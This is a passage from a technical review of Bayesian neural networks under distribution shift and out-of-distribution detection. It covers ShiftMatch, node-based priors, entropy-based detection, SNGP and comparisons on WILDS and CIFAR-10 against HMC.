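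The experiments match this calculation for noise. On MNIST with added Gaussian noise, HMC at $T=0.001$ was about as robust as SGD. On other corruptions, low temperatures did little. At $T=0.01$, the convolutional MNIST networks lost accuracy on brightened and striped digits, and on average over all corruptions they were not much better than at $T=1$. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors helped with noise but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. A cold posterior also concentrates on fewer settings of the weights, so it loses part of the averaging that makes HMC accurate on ordinary photographs.

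### Matching the test images to the training images

EmpCov changes the posterior, so it requires a new sampling run. For the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, that would mean repeating a run in which each sample took about an hour on 512 chips. Wang and Aitchison avoid this by reusing the published HMC samples unchanged and altering what passes through the networks at test time.

They begin by showing that EmpCov can be seen as a change to the images instead of the prior. Multiplying the images by the square root of $\Sigma$ and using ordinary random weights gives a neuron's input the same distribution as EmpCov does. The effect is to fade out the directions along which the training images hardly vary. Their own method, ShiftMatch, adjusts a batch of test images until its statistics match those of the training images:

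$$\text{ShiftMatch}(H)=(H-m_{\text{test}})\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+m_{\text{train}}.$$

Each row of $H$ holds the values for one test image, $m_{\text{test}}$ and $m_{\text{train}}$ are averages, and $C_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are covariance matrices. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training images and 0.5 on the corrupted ones, ShiftMatch multiplies its deviations from the average by 0.2. If the feature never varied during training, ShiftMatch removes its variation. The formula changes nothing when applied to the training images, so the old HMC samples remain valid.

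ShiftMatch repeats the adjustment at every layer, whereas EmpCov affects only the first. To keep the matrices small, ShiftMatch treats each channel separately and handles rows and columns one after the other. Wang and Aitchison prove that, given enough images, ShiftMatch can undo a uniform blur completely, because blur weakens fine detail by a fixed proportion and matching the covariances restores it.

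The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ShiftMatch added on CIFAR-10-C at each corruption strength. The last column gives the same figure for a simpler adjustment that matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

| Corruption strength | Standard network | Deep ensemble | HMC | HMC, mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
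| 3 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 24.6 | 21.9 |

The same correction helped HMC about twice as much as the ensemble at high strengths and brought the two about level, but the Bayesian average showed no clear advantage. HMC's weakness on this network therefore came largely from changes in the statistics of its features, and correcting only the mean and variance of each channel was enough for most of the improvement.

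ShiftMatch also has an advantage over the other methods because it uses a whole batch of similarly corrupted test images, which isn't available when a camera takes a single blurred picture. When batches were half clean and half corrupted, ShiftMatch still improved accuracy, but by less. On MNIST-C it did poorly on translated digits. The ensemble had a lower ECE than HMC with ShiftMatch, though Wang and Aitchison warn that ECE is hard to compare between methods whose accuracies differ so much.

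### Noise on nodes instead of weights

Another remedy is to keep one trained value for each weight and put the uncertainty in the hidden nodes. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, multiply the output of each hidden node by its own random number and use variational inference to fit an approximate posterior over these numbers.

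This avoids the black-pixel problem. If a corrupted corner pixel has the value 0.5, the network multiplies it by a trained weight near zero, and a random factor cannot make the resulting signal large. The posterior also has far fewer dimensions, because there are far fewer nodes than weights.

Trinh and colleagues argue that the node noise has a second benefit. During training, the network has to give the correct label even though noise disturbs the signals at every layer. Some of these disturbances resemble the effects of real corruptions, so the network learns to tolerate them. More varied noise should cover more corruptions, and for this reason they add a reward for the entropy of the noise distribution to the usual variational objective:

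$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma=\mathcal{L}+\gamma\,H[q(Z)].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the evidence lower bound, $q(Z)$ is the distribution of the random factors, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the reward. This is equivalent to approximating a "hot" posterior with a temperature of $1+\gamma$. Low temperatures help weight-based networks under noise because they shrink random weights that the training data did not constrain. High temperatures can help node-based networks because the labels constrain the random factors, and training adapts the weights to them.

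In tests with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, node-based networks had lower error and NLL than an improved form of standard training, a stochastic-gradient sampler and SWAG. On CIFAR-10, SWAG did best. The node-based networks had a worse ECE than the other methods on clean CIFAR-100 images, but their ECE stayed fairly low as corruption increased, while that of the other methods rose quickly. The best value of $\gamma$ increased with the severity of the corruption, and values that suited heavily corrupted images reduced performance on clean ones, so the user has to decide in advance how much corruption to prepare for. Trinh and colleagues did not include HMC networks in these comparisons, so the claim that node noise avoids HMC's problem rests mainly on the argument about point-estimate weights.

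### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Not all more recent Bayesian methods show the weakness to noise. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (2026) tests networks that classify three-dimensional shapes and have rotation built into their layers. Bayesian and standard versions trained on clean shapes were about equally accurate up to a noise level of 0.4. At 0.9, the highest level, the Bayesian version was 81.8% accurate and the standard one 75.7%. If the Bayesian version used approximate inference, as nearly all practical Bayesian networks do, this doesn't contradict the HMC results. But approximation alone wouldn't explain why it beat standard training, since mean-field inference, which is also approximate, did worse than standard training under Gaussian noise on MNIST.

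Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, disagree with Izmailov and colleagues about how a network should treat an input direction that did not vary in training. They consider a logistic regression with two features, one of which is constant in the training data, so the data cannot separate that feature's coefficient from the intercept. The EmpCov prior would make the coefficient small, so the model would nearly ignore the feature when it later changed. Slavutsky and Blei instead want the model to become less certain, because the feature might matter.

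Whether a network should stay confident when a feature takes an unfamiliar value depends on the feature. Noise in the corner of an MNIST image is unrelated to the digit, so the network should ignore it and stay confident. In a medical image, an unfamiliar value might indicate a condition absent from the training data, and then a confident prediction would be dangerous. A network can't distinguish the two cases from the training images alone.

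An ordinary posterior depends only on the training data, so it is the same for every new image. Slavutsky and Blei replace the prior $p(w)$ with one that depends on the new input, and train a second network to produce a distribution over the last layer's weights for each input. To prepare this second network for distribution shift, they train it on many small random samples of the training data, some of which differ noticeably from the full set.

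On CIFAR-10 images with defocus blur, glass blur or altered contrast, a method whose prior depends on the test input was more accurate than three methods that base their uncertainty on distance from the training data. However, a tenth of the 5,000 training images were corrupted, so the networks had seen some examples of the corruption they were tested on. The comparison also left out HMC and deep ensembles, so it doesn't show whether such a prior would fix the failures reported in 2021.

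## Whether high entropy marks unfamiliar inputs

A detector based on a Bayesian network's entropy only works if the sampled networks disagree about images far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this disagreement. It also requires that uncertainty about the label indicate an unfamiliar image, and Li and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

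### Two hypotheses

D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model that can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which give different outputs for every input. The training data come from $g$ and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data rule out $h$, the posterior puts all its probability on $g$. The model's predictions then have no uncertainty for any input, including those far outside the training range.

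Suppose $g$ and $h$ differ by 1 at every input, the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each function has a prior probability of one half. A single observation that falls exactly on $g$ makes $g$ about 270,000 times as probable as $h$. The posterior standard deviation of the output is then about 0.002, both at the observed input and at an input a thousand units away.

The inference in this example is exact. The model is certain far from the data because its prior contains no functions that match $g$ near the data and differ from it elsewhere. Neural networks can represent a huge variety of functions, and their priors may contain many of this kind, but D'Angelo and Henning doubted that this was enough to make the networks uncertain far from the data. They tested this first on infinitely wide networks, for which inference can be exact, to keep errors from approximate inference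 out of the results.

### Kernels and distance from the data

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of random contributions, one from each hidden unit. If the prior variance of the output weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian as the layer grows. In the limit, the outputs for any set of images are jointly Gaussian, so the network is a Gaussian process. Neal showed this in 1996, and later work extended it to deeper networks. The covariance between the outputs for two images, $k(x,x')$, is the kernel, and its form depends on the activation function.

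For regression with Gaussian noise, the exact posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is the prior variance, $k(x_*,x_*)$, reduced by an amount that depends on the training data. The variance in the Gaussian process activations of Bergna and colleagues has the same form.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, depends only on the distance between inputs. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the data barely reduce it unless $x_*$ lies near a training input. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the size of this reduction resembles a standard estimate of how densely the training data cover a region. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data, which is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

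The kernel of a wide ReLU network behaves differently. Without bias terms, and up to a constant factor, it is

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. Suppose the network has seen one training image, $x_1$, without noise. Multiplying every value in $x_1$ by 10 gives an image far away from it, but the angle is 0, and the posterior variance is exactly 0. An image as long as $x_1$ but at right angles to it is much closer, yet it keeps 90% of its prior variance. The prior variance also grows with the squared length of the input, so before seeing any data this network is almost certain about an image whose values are all near zero.

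Bias terms soften these effects, but D'Angelo and Henning included them and still found that the prior variance depended on the input and that the kernel did not track distance. The activation function also matters a great deal, as a wide network with cosine activations gave almost the same uncertainty as the RBF kernel on their two-dimensional data.

### From toy data to digits

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning also ran HMC on small ones. They used 20 training points in two clusters on a plane, and five chains of 5,000 steps each. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the matching infinite network. On a second dataset, with points in two concentric rings, the ReLU networks failed to become uncertain in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings, while the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places. HMC gave similar results when they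 treated the two-cluster problem as classification, although the density argument has no exact counterpart for classification.

The prior on the weights, as well as the architecture, affects uncertainty away from the data. In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, one with a variance that shrank with the layer's width and one with a fixed variance. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it was very different.

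These examples show that a network can make confident predictions in regions without training data even when Bayesian inference is accurate, but not that this happens with images or that an RBF kernel would prevent it. D'Angelo and Henning's test on MNIST is less favourable to the RBF kernel. They split the digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and did exact inference on 1,000 training images for each pair. The unfamiliar images were either the other eight digits or Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over the five pairs.

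| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The ReLU kernel detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best RBF kernels. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to pixel distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no single length scale $\ell$ could fully separate the two groups. In the two-dimensional slices of image space that D'Angelo and Henning searched, the ReLU kernel was most certain about images that barely looked like digits, a fault that the AUROC doesn't measure.

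Researchers often present a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs as evidence that a new method approximates the posterior well. The score isn't evidence of this if nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on that task.

### Generalisation against detection

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation and good detection can conflict. They drew 35 noisy points from about two periods of a sine wave and fitted two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, whose prior assumes that the pattern repeats forever. The periodic model had about half the mean squared error on test data (0.014 compared with 0.029) and gave the training data a higher marginal likelihood. But its prior also made it confident far outside the range of the data, where the RBF model was uncertain.

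If the wave does continue, the periodic model is right to be confident and its predictions are correct, but its low entropy doesn't show a user that an input comes from outside the training range. The EmpCov prior of Izmailov and colleagues involves the same choice between generalising and flagging unfamiliar inputs, because it makes a network ignore directions in which the training images didn't vary. D'Angelo and Henning cite it as a prior that specifies how to generalise beyond the data.

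A single sine-wave example can't establish how common the conflict is, but Li and colleagues also found it in a realistic setting. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which adds a second set of images and trains the network to give them equal class probabilities. Compared with ordinary training, this improved the detection of most unfamiliar datasets, but accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of the CIFAR-10 classes fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to make uncertain predictions on a wide range of images, including some that it could have classified.

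### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues' main objection is that entropy measures how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to choose. This objection would apply even if the sampled networks disagreed wherever they should. Li and colleagues identify two kinds of image for which entropy is a misleading guide to familiarity.

Some familiar images are ambiguous. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several of its 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Networks were much less certain about the ambiguous photographs than about other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

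Networks confidently misclassify other unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on only the automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10 and then gave it dogs. Its confidence had almost the same distribution on dogs as on trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on close-ups of striped patterns as on ImageNet photographs, and every score based on the logits distinguished the two about as well as chance.

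Across 14 ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. An entropy threshold set the same way accepted more than 60%. These rates describe one strict threshold, but they show that entropy would be a weak safeguard for a user who can tolerate few familiar images being flagged as unfamiliar.

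### Bayesian methods, ensembles and larger networks

Li and colleagues took the features of an 18-layer ImageNet network, trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used the Laplace approximation to get a distribution over that layer's weights. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, until it was close to the standard network's. This agrees with their thought experiment about unlimited data and with the results of Raina and Schmah, whose Bayesian network had a smaller advantage on Fashion-MNIST when they trained on more digits.

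A single linear layer on fixed features is an easy case for this argument because it has few weights, and the data soon determine them. In the experiment, the Bayesian method lost its advantage over the standard network but did not do worse. Li and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to deep ensembles, but they ran no experiment on them.

More recent evidence on ensembles goes the other way. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet and tested them on Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The deep ensemble was clearly better than the single network at detecting these images. Ensemble members can therefore still disagree usefully after training on more than a million ImageNet photographs, which for networks of this size is far from the unlimited data in the thought experiment.

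Larger networks also do better, but they still accept many unfamiliar images. At the confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, a 50-layer network also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD. ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The classifier was trained on examples of both, an advantage no real detector has, yet even with ViT-G/14 its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. They attribute the shortfall to information missing from the features, which no score computed from those features could recover. Strictly, the result shows a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

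Pretraining data can also make detection look better than it is. In a comparison of 54 networks, those with a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn.

### Priors on functions

If the usual weight priors leave a network certain in regions without training data, one remedy is to choose a prior on functions that stays uncertain there. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel would be a natural choice, but variational inference can't use it directly because the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the Gaussian process is infinite. Even a network with a million weights can produce only a limited family of functions, whereas the Gaussian process spreads its probability over infinitely many dimensions. The divergence between a bell curve confined to a line and one that covers a plane is infinite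 for the same reason. Cinquin and Bamler make the network's divergence from the Gaussian process finite by adding a tiny amount of variance in every direction to both distributions.

This answers D'Angelo and Henning's objection in principle, since the user now decides how uncertain the network should be away from the training data. But training can enforce that decision only by comparing the network with the prior on particular images, and D'Angelo and Henning say that choosing these images resembles training on out-of-distribution data.

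Cinquin and Bamler's results depend heavily on which images they used to enforce the prior. They measured how accurately a threshold on uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, their method reached 85.3% with random noise and 99.7% with handwritten Japanese characters. Mean-field inference, which uses no extra images, reached 80.5%. On MNIST, their method with noise was no better than mean-field inference (92.1% against 92.8%), but with the Japanese characters it reached 98.0%.

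Real extra images don't always help. When Cinquin and Bamler ran the function-space method of Rudner and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, the Japanese characters gave 77.9%, compared with 80.2% for noise. Rudner and colleagues had found that the same characters clearly helped. The two papers use different measures and training procedures, so the benefit seems to depend on the method's details as well as the images.

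Rudner and colleagues also provide some evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. With CIFAR-100 as the extra images, their network classified 81.2% of mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.9% for the standard network, and it was better at detecting SVHN images. On rotated MNIST digits, it had higher entropy than the other methods, and its Brier score worsened the least. Outlier exposure had reduced accuracy under similar shifts, so how a method uses the extra images probably matters.

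Function-space priors only partly meet Li and colleagues' objection, because the network learns to be uncertain about images like the extra ones, and the user has to guess in advance what unfamiliar images will look like. Li and colleagues demonstrate this problem in a related method, which adds a "none of these" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

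### Distance-aware last layers

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, start by asking what a classifier should predict for an input about which it has no information. They assume the worst case, in which the true label is always the one that hurts the prediction most. With ten classes, a network that gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others then has a Brier score of 0.181, while equal probabilities score 0.09 whatever the label is. Equal probabilities are the best answer under this assumption, and the best prediction overall is a mixture:

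$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar})+\tfrac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unfamiliar}).$$

If a CIFAR-10 network assigns 97% probability to "ship" but the image has only a 40% chance of being familiar, the network should lower that probability to about 45%.

This result supports Li and colleagues' point, because the formula requires a separate probability that the image is familiar, which an ordinary classifier doesn't estimate. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the worst case is too pessimistic when an unfamiliar class is related to a trained one. For example, a CIFAR-10 network could sensibly favour "truck" for a pickup truck.

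Their method, the spectral-normalised Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), uses distance from the training data as a substitute for that probability. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance. This doesn't help if the earlier layers give a new image the same features as a familiar one (feature collapse). Li and colleagues found this in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and detecting dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 53.7%.

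To prevent collapse, SNGP limits how much each hidden layer can stretch the differences between its inputs. In a residual network, each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ can change distances by at most a factor $c<1$, then

$$\lVert (x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\rVert\ \geq\ (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

With the limit set to $c=0.1$, two different images keep at least about 35% of their original distance after ten blocks, so they can't end up at the same point. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Liu and colleagues found that the network stayed overconfident far from the data with either the limit or the new last layer alone, but not with both.

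Liu and colleagues report that SNGP beat other single-network methods on image and language tasks and improved further when combined with ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg write that it matches a deep ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs with close to the computation of a single forward pass, but misses the uncertainty between separate solutions that an ensemble captures. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments of Mahfoozi and colleagues, a small transformer with a last layer like SNGP's was barely better calibrated than a standard one.

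SNGP overcomes D'Angelo and Henning's objection, at least when distances in its feature space are meaningful, which is hard to guarantee. Preserving pixel distances prevents feature collapse, but the RBF kernel was unreliable on MNIST because it used pixel distance. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) suggests that the network can still learn features in which distances are more meaningful. However, Li and colleagues found that most feature directions were irrelevant to any particular detection task. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the directions most useful for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

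### Separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Predictive entropy doesn't reliably separate ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones because it combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) recommends measuring disagreement between sampled networks instead. An ambiguous image on which all the networks agree then gets a low score, so the detector doesn't mistake it for an unfamiliar one. The 2021 paper on label noise takes a similar approach within a single network, combining a model of noisy labels with SNGP's last layer.

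A separate score helps with ambiguous images, but it can't help with images that all the networks misread in the same way. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 test, one such score, mutual information, was much worse than entropy at detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to a confidence score. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

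Estimating how common an image is in the training data also has problems as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues describe a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures how often each breed appears will typically judge any dog to be 100 times more unusual than any cat. The rarity of a breed is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect other animals, so a model of how often dogs and cats appear overall would suit that purpose better. In an experiment on ImageNet features, Li and colleagues found that a density model got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD as they made it fit the familiar images worse. The RBF kernel's uncertainty, which is roughly a constant minus the density, is therefore a less secure ideal than the toy examples suggest.

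### Flagging likely errors

Many users need to know whether to trust a prediction but not where the image came from. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues called for researchers to rethink how they evaluate failure detection in image classification. A detector meant to catch errors should flag any image that the network gets wrong, wherever the image comes from.

Part of Li and colleagues' objection does not apply when the goal is to avoid errors. High entropy on an ambiguous ImageNet photograph is then useful, because the network is more likely to choose a label that the test counts as wrong. Li and colleagues also note that, for many applications, a network that copes with noisy images or images from a different hospital is better than one that only reports that they are different.

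Researchers test this ability through selective prediction. They remove the images with the most uncertain predictions, measure accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for every possible share of removed images. If a network gets 8 of 10 images right and its two errors are its most uncertain predictions, removing 20% of the images raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images removed summarises performance.

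In the ImageNet tests by Hofman and colleagues, the single network was highly competitive at finding errors, although some methods beat it. It was clearly worse than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images from Textures and iNaturalist. The two tests measure different abilities, since the first used total uncertainty and the second used only the epistemic part. An ensemble's extra computation may bring little benefit when most images are of familiar kinds, and more when many come from new classes.

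Selective prediction doesn't solve the problem of confident misclassifications. LeNet-5 would still accept the dog images as trucks, and every one would be an error. The ordinary test would never reveal these errors because it uses only familiar images.

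## Results with larger networks and real-world shifts

The ranking of methods already differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10-C, where Ovadia and colleagues ranked deep ensembles first. Both tests used small networks trained from scratch and computer-generated shifts. In practice, a network often starts from pretrained weights, and the shift comes from a new camera, laboratory or year, with several things changing at once.

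### Six datasets with natural shifts

Seligmann and colleagues ran their comparison on WILDS, a public collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in real use. Their main results cover six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What makes the test hard | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | estimate an area's wealth from satellite images | new countries | ResNet-18 |
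| iWildCam | name one of 182 species in wildlife-camera photographs | new camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | name one of 62 types of building or land use from satellite images | later years, scored on the worst world region | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | name one of 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | new experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | decide whether an online comment is toxic | scored on the demographic group with the worst accuracy | DistilBERT |
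| Amazon | predict the star rating of a product review | new reviewers | DistilBERT |

The first four networks are convolutional, and DistilBERT is a small language transformer. Every task except PovertyMap starts from a pretrained network, and for those tasks mean-field inference and Laplace put a distribution over only the last layer's weights. The comparison also includes Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, SNGP and three newer variational methods. Seligmann and colleagues then built ensembles of approximately Bayesian networks, for example by training several SWAG networks separately and sampling predictions from each.

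### Ensembles of image networks

The signed ECE in this table is accuracy minus confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence.

| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam signed ECE | FMoW accuracy, worst region | FMoW signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 70.8% | −0.140 | 31.0% | −0.526 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0% | −0.138 | 30.7% | −0.520 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | −0.117 | 30.8% | −0.500 |
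| Mean-field, last layer | 71.8% | −0.093 | 30.6% | −0.448 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | −0.015 | 34.2% | −0.271 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76.3% | −0.008 | 35.3% | −0.253 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 76.2% | −0.033 | 33.8% | −0.270 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 74.8% | −0.012 | 33.9% | −0.233 |

Most of the gain comes from using several networks instead of one. Making the members Bayesian adds at most one percentage point of accuracy, and sometimes nothing. As on corrupted CIFAR-10, the ensemble changes confidence more than accuracy. In the worst FMoW region, the standard network classified 31% of images correctly, and its signed ECE implies an average confidence of about 84%. The deep ensemble classified 34% correctly with a confidence of about 61%, which is still far too high. The comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled network, so it doesn't show how much of the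 drop in confidence a single temperature could have achieved.

Ensembles of any kind are less confident than their members, which helps only if the members are overconfident. On iWildCam, last-layer Laplace had the best signed ECE of the single networks (−0.052, overconfident), but an ensemble of Laplace networks was underconfident (+0.046). On FMoW, last-layer Laplace was only 21% accurate in the worst region and was more overconfident than the standard network.

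RxRx1 was the hardest task. The standard network identified the correct treatment in 8.3% of the cell images, the deep ensemble in 12.2%, and last-layer mean-field inference in only 3.8%. The variational method iVON was nearly perfectly calibrated, with a signed ECE of −0.009, but its accuracy was only 0.3%. On PovertyMap, the differences between most methods were smaller than the variation between data splits.

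Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue images. Seligmann and colleagues found that the whole loss of accuracy on its shifted images disappeared when batch normalisation used statistics from the test batch instead of the training set. Wang and Aitchison's ShiftMatch uses the same effect. A method's rank on such a dataset may therefore depend more on its normalisation layers than on how it treats the weights.

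### Fine-tuned language models

On the two text datasets, ensembling did almost nothing.

| Method | CivilComments accuracy, worst group | CivilComments signed ECE | Amazon accuracy | Amazon signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 42.0% | −0.353 | 65.5% | −0.067 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | −0.417 | 65.7% | −0.019 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | −0.184 | 63.9% | +0.031 |
| Mean-field, last layer | 53.7% | −0.361 | 69.5% | −0.154 |
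| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | −0.349 | 65.9% | −0.058 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 42.9% | −0.183 | 64.6% | +0.040 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 52.5% | −0.338 | 70.9% | −0.105 |

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members make similar predictions because they all start from the same pretrained weights and end up in the same region of the posterior. That can't be the whole explanation, because the iWildCam members also shared their pretrained weights, apart from a randomly initialized last layer, and that ensemble gained more than four points. The text networks also trained for nearly as long, with 84,000 updates on CivilComments against 97,000 on iWildCam. The cause may lie in the architecture. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may not extend to other transformers.

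On text, mean-field inference and the related Rank-1 VI were the most accurate single-network methods, although mean-field inference had done very badly on the cell images. Mean-field inference beat the standard network by almost 12 points on the worst CivilComments group. Weaker regularisation explains at most part of this gap, because the standard network improved with a smaller weight penalty but stayed behind. The mean-field network's predicted probabilities were no better, however, and on Amazon it was more than twice as overconfident as the standard network.

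SWAG looks best calibrated on the worst CivilComments group but not over all comments, where its signed ECE was +0.152, compared with −0.012 for the standard network. SWAG was less confident everywhere, which improved calibration on the group where the network was usually wrong and worsened it on the rest.

More recent work puts the distribution on the part of a language model that fine-tuning changes. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a small correction to it:

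$$W=W_{\text{pre}}+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 8, $B$ and $A$ together have about 66,000 entries, compared with almost 17 million in $W$. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes $A$ and $B$ random. Each depends on a still smaller random matrix, whose distribution the method fits by variational inference. If that distribution shrinks to a point and the remaining noise vanishes, the method becomes ordinary LoRA.

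Lin and colleagues tested models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Compared with LoRA, their method needs about 0.42 million more parameters and 1.2 times the training time. They report strong calibration under distribution shift with competitive accuracy. They also report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL, but the abstract does not link these figures to shifted data. Because they trained with label smoothing, which itself affects confidence, isolating the effect of the Bayesian part requires a comparison with LoRA models trained the same way.

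### Which methods come closest to HMC

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions better than mean-field variational inference did. Seligmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with more methods, using the published HMC samples. They measured the total variation between each method's predictions and HMC's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, a prediction of 90% ship and 10% airplane is 0.3 away from one of 60% ship and 40% airplane. They also counted how often each method chose the same label as HMC.

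| Method | Distance from HMC, clean | Distance, strongest corruption | Same label, clean | Same label, strongest corruption | Accuracy, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.172 | 0.390 | 90.6% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.161 | 0.353 | 90.0% | 69.8% | 58.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.310 | 92.3% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 0.277 | 92.0% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
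| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.277 | 91.0% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.107 | 0.228 | 92.7% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

Dropout and SWAG, which each cover the region around a single solution, came closer to HMC than the ensemble did, as measured by total variation. The ensemble also did better than mean-field inference here, so the 2021 finding still holds. The two studies disagree only if dropout, SWAG and mean-field inference are treated as one group.

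Which method looks closest to HMC also depends on the measure. On clean images, the ensemble picked the same label as HMC more often than dropout or SWAG did. HMC and SWAG were both underconfident on these images, with signed ECEs of +0.068 and +0.042, while the ensemble was almost exactly calibrated (+0.003). SWAG's smaller distance from HMC may be partly due to their shared underconfidence.

Closeness to HMC is a poor predictor of robustness. HMC classified only 59.2% of the most heavily corrupted images correctly, for the reasons given in the earlier section on neglected directions. Dropout, one of the methods closest to HMC, did worse than the standard network on these images.

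### Local uncertainty inside an ensemble

A deep ensemble does not account for the width of each posterior peak, so adding SWAG or Laplace to its members should approximate the posterior better. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested this with 30 separately trained networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images, film reviews and molecules. They added SWAG, last-layer Laplace or a more flexible version of Laplace to each network, then formed ensembles of up to 20.

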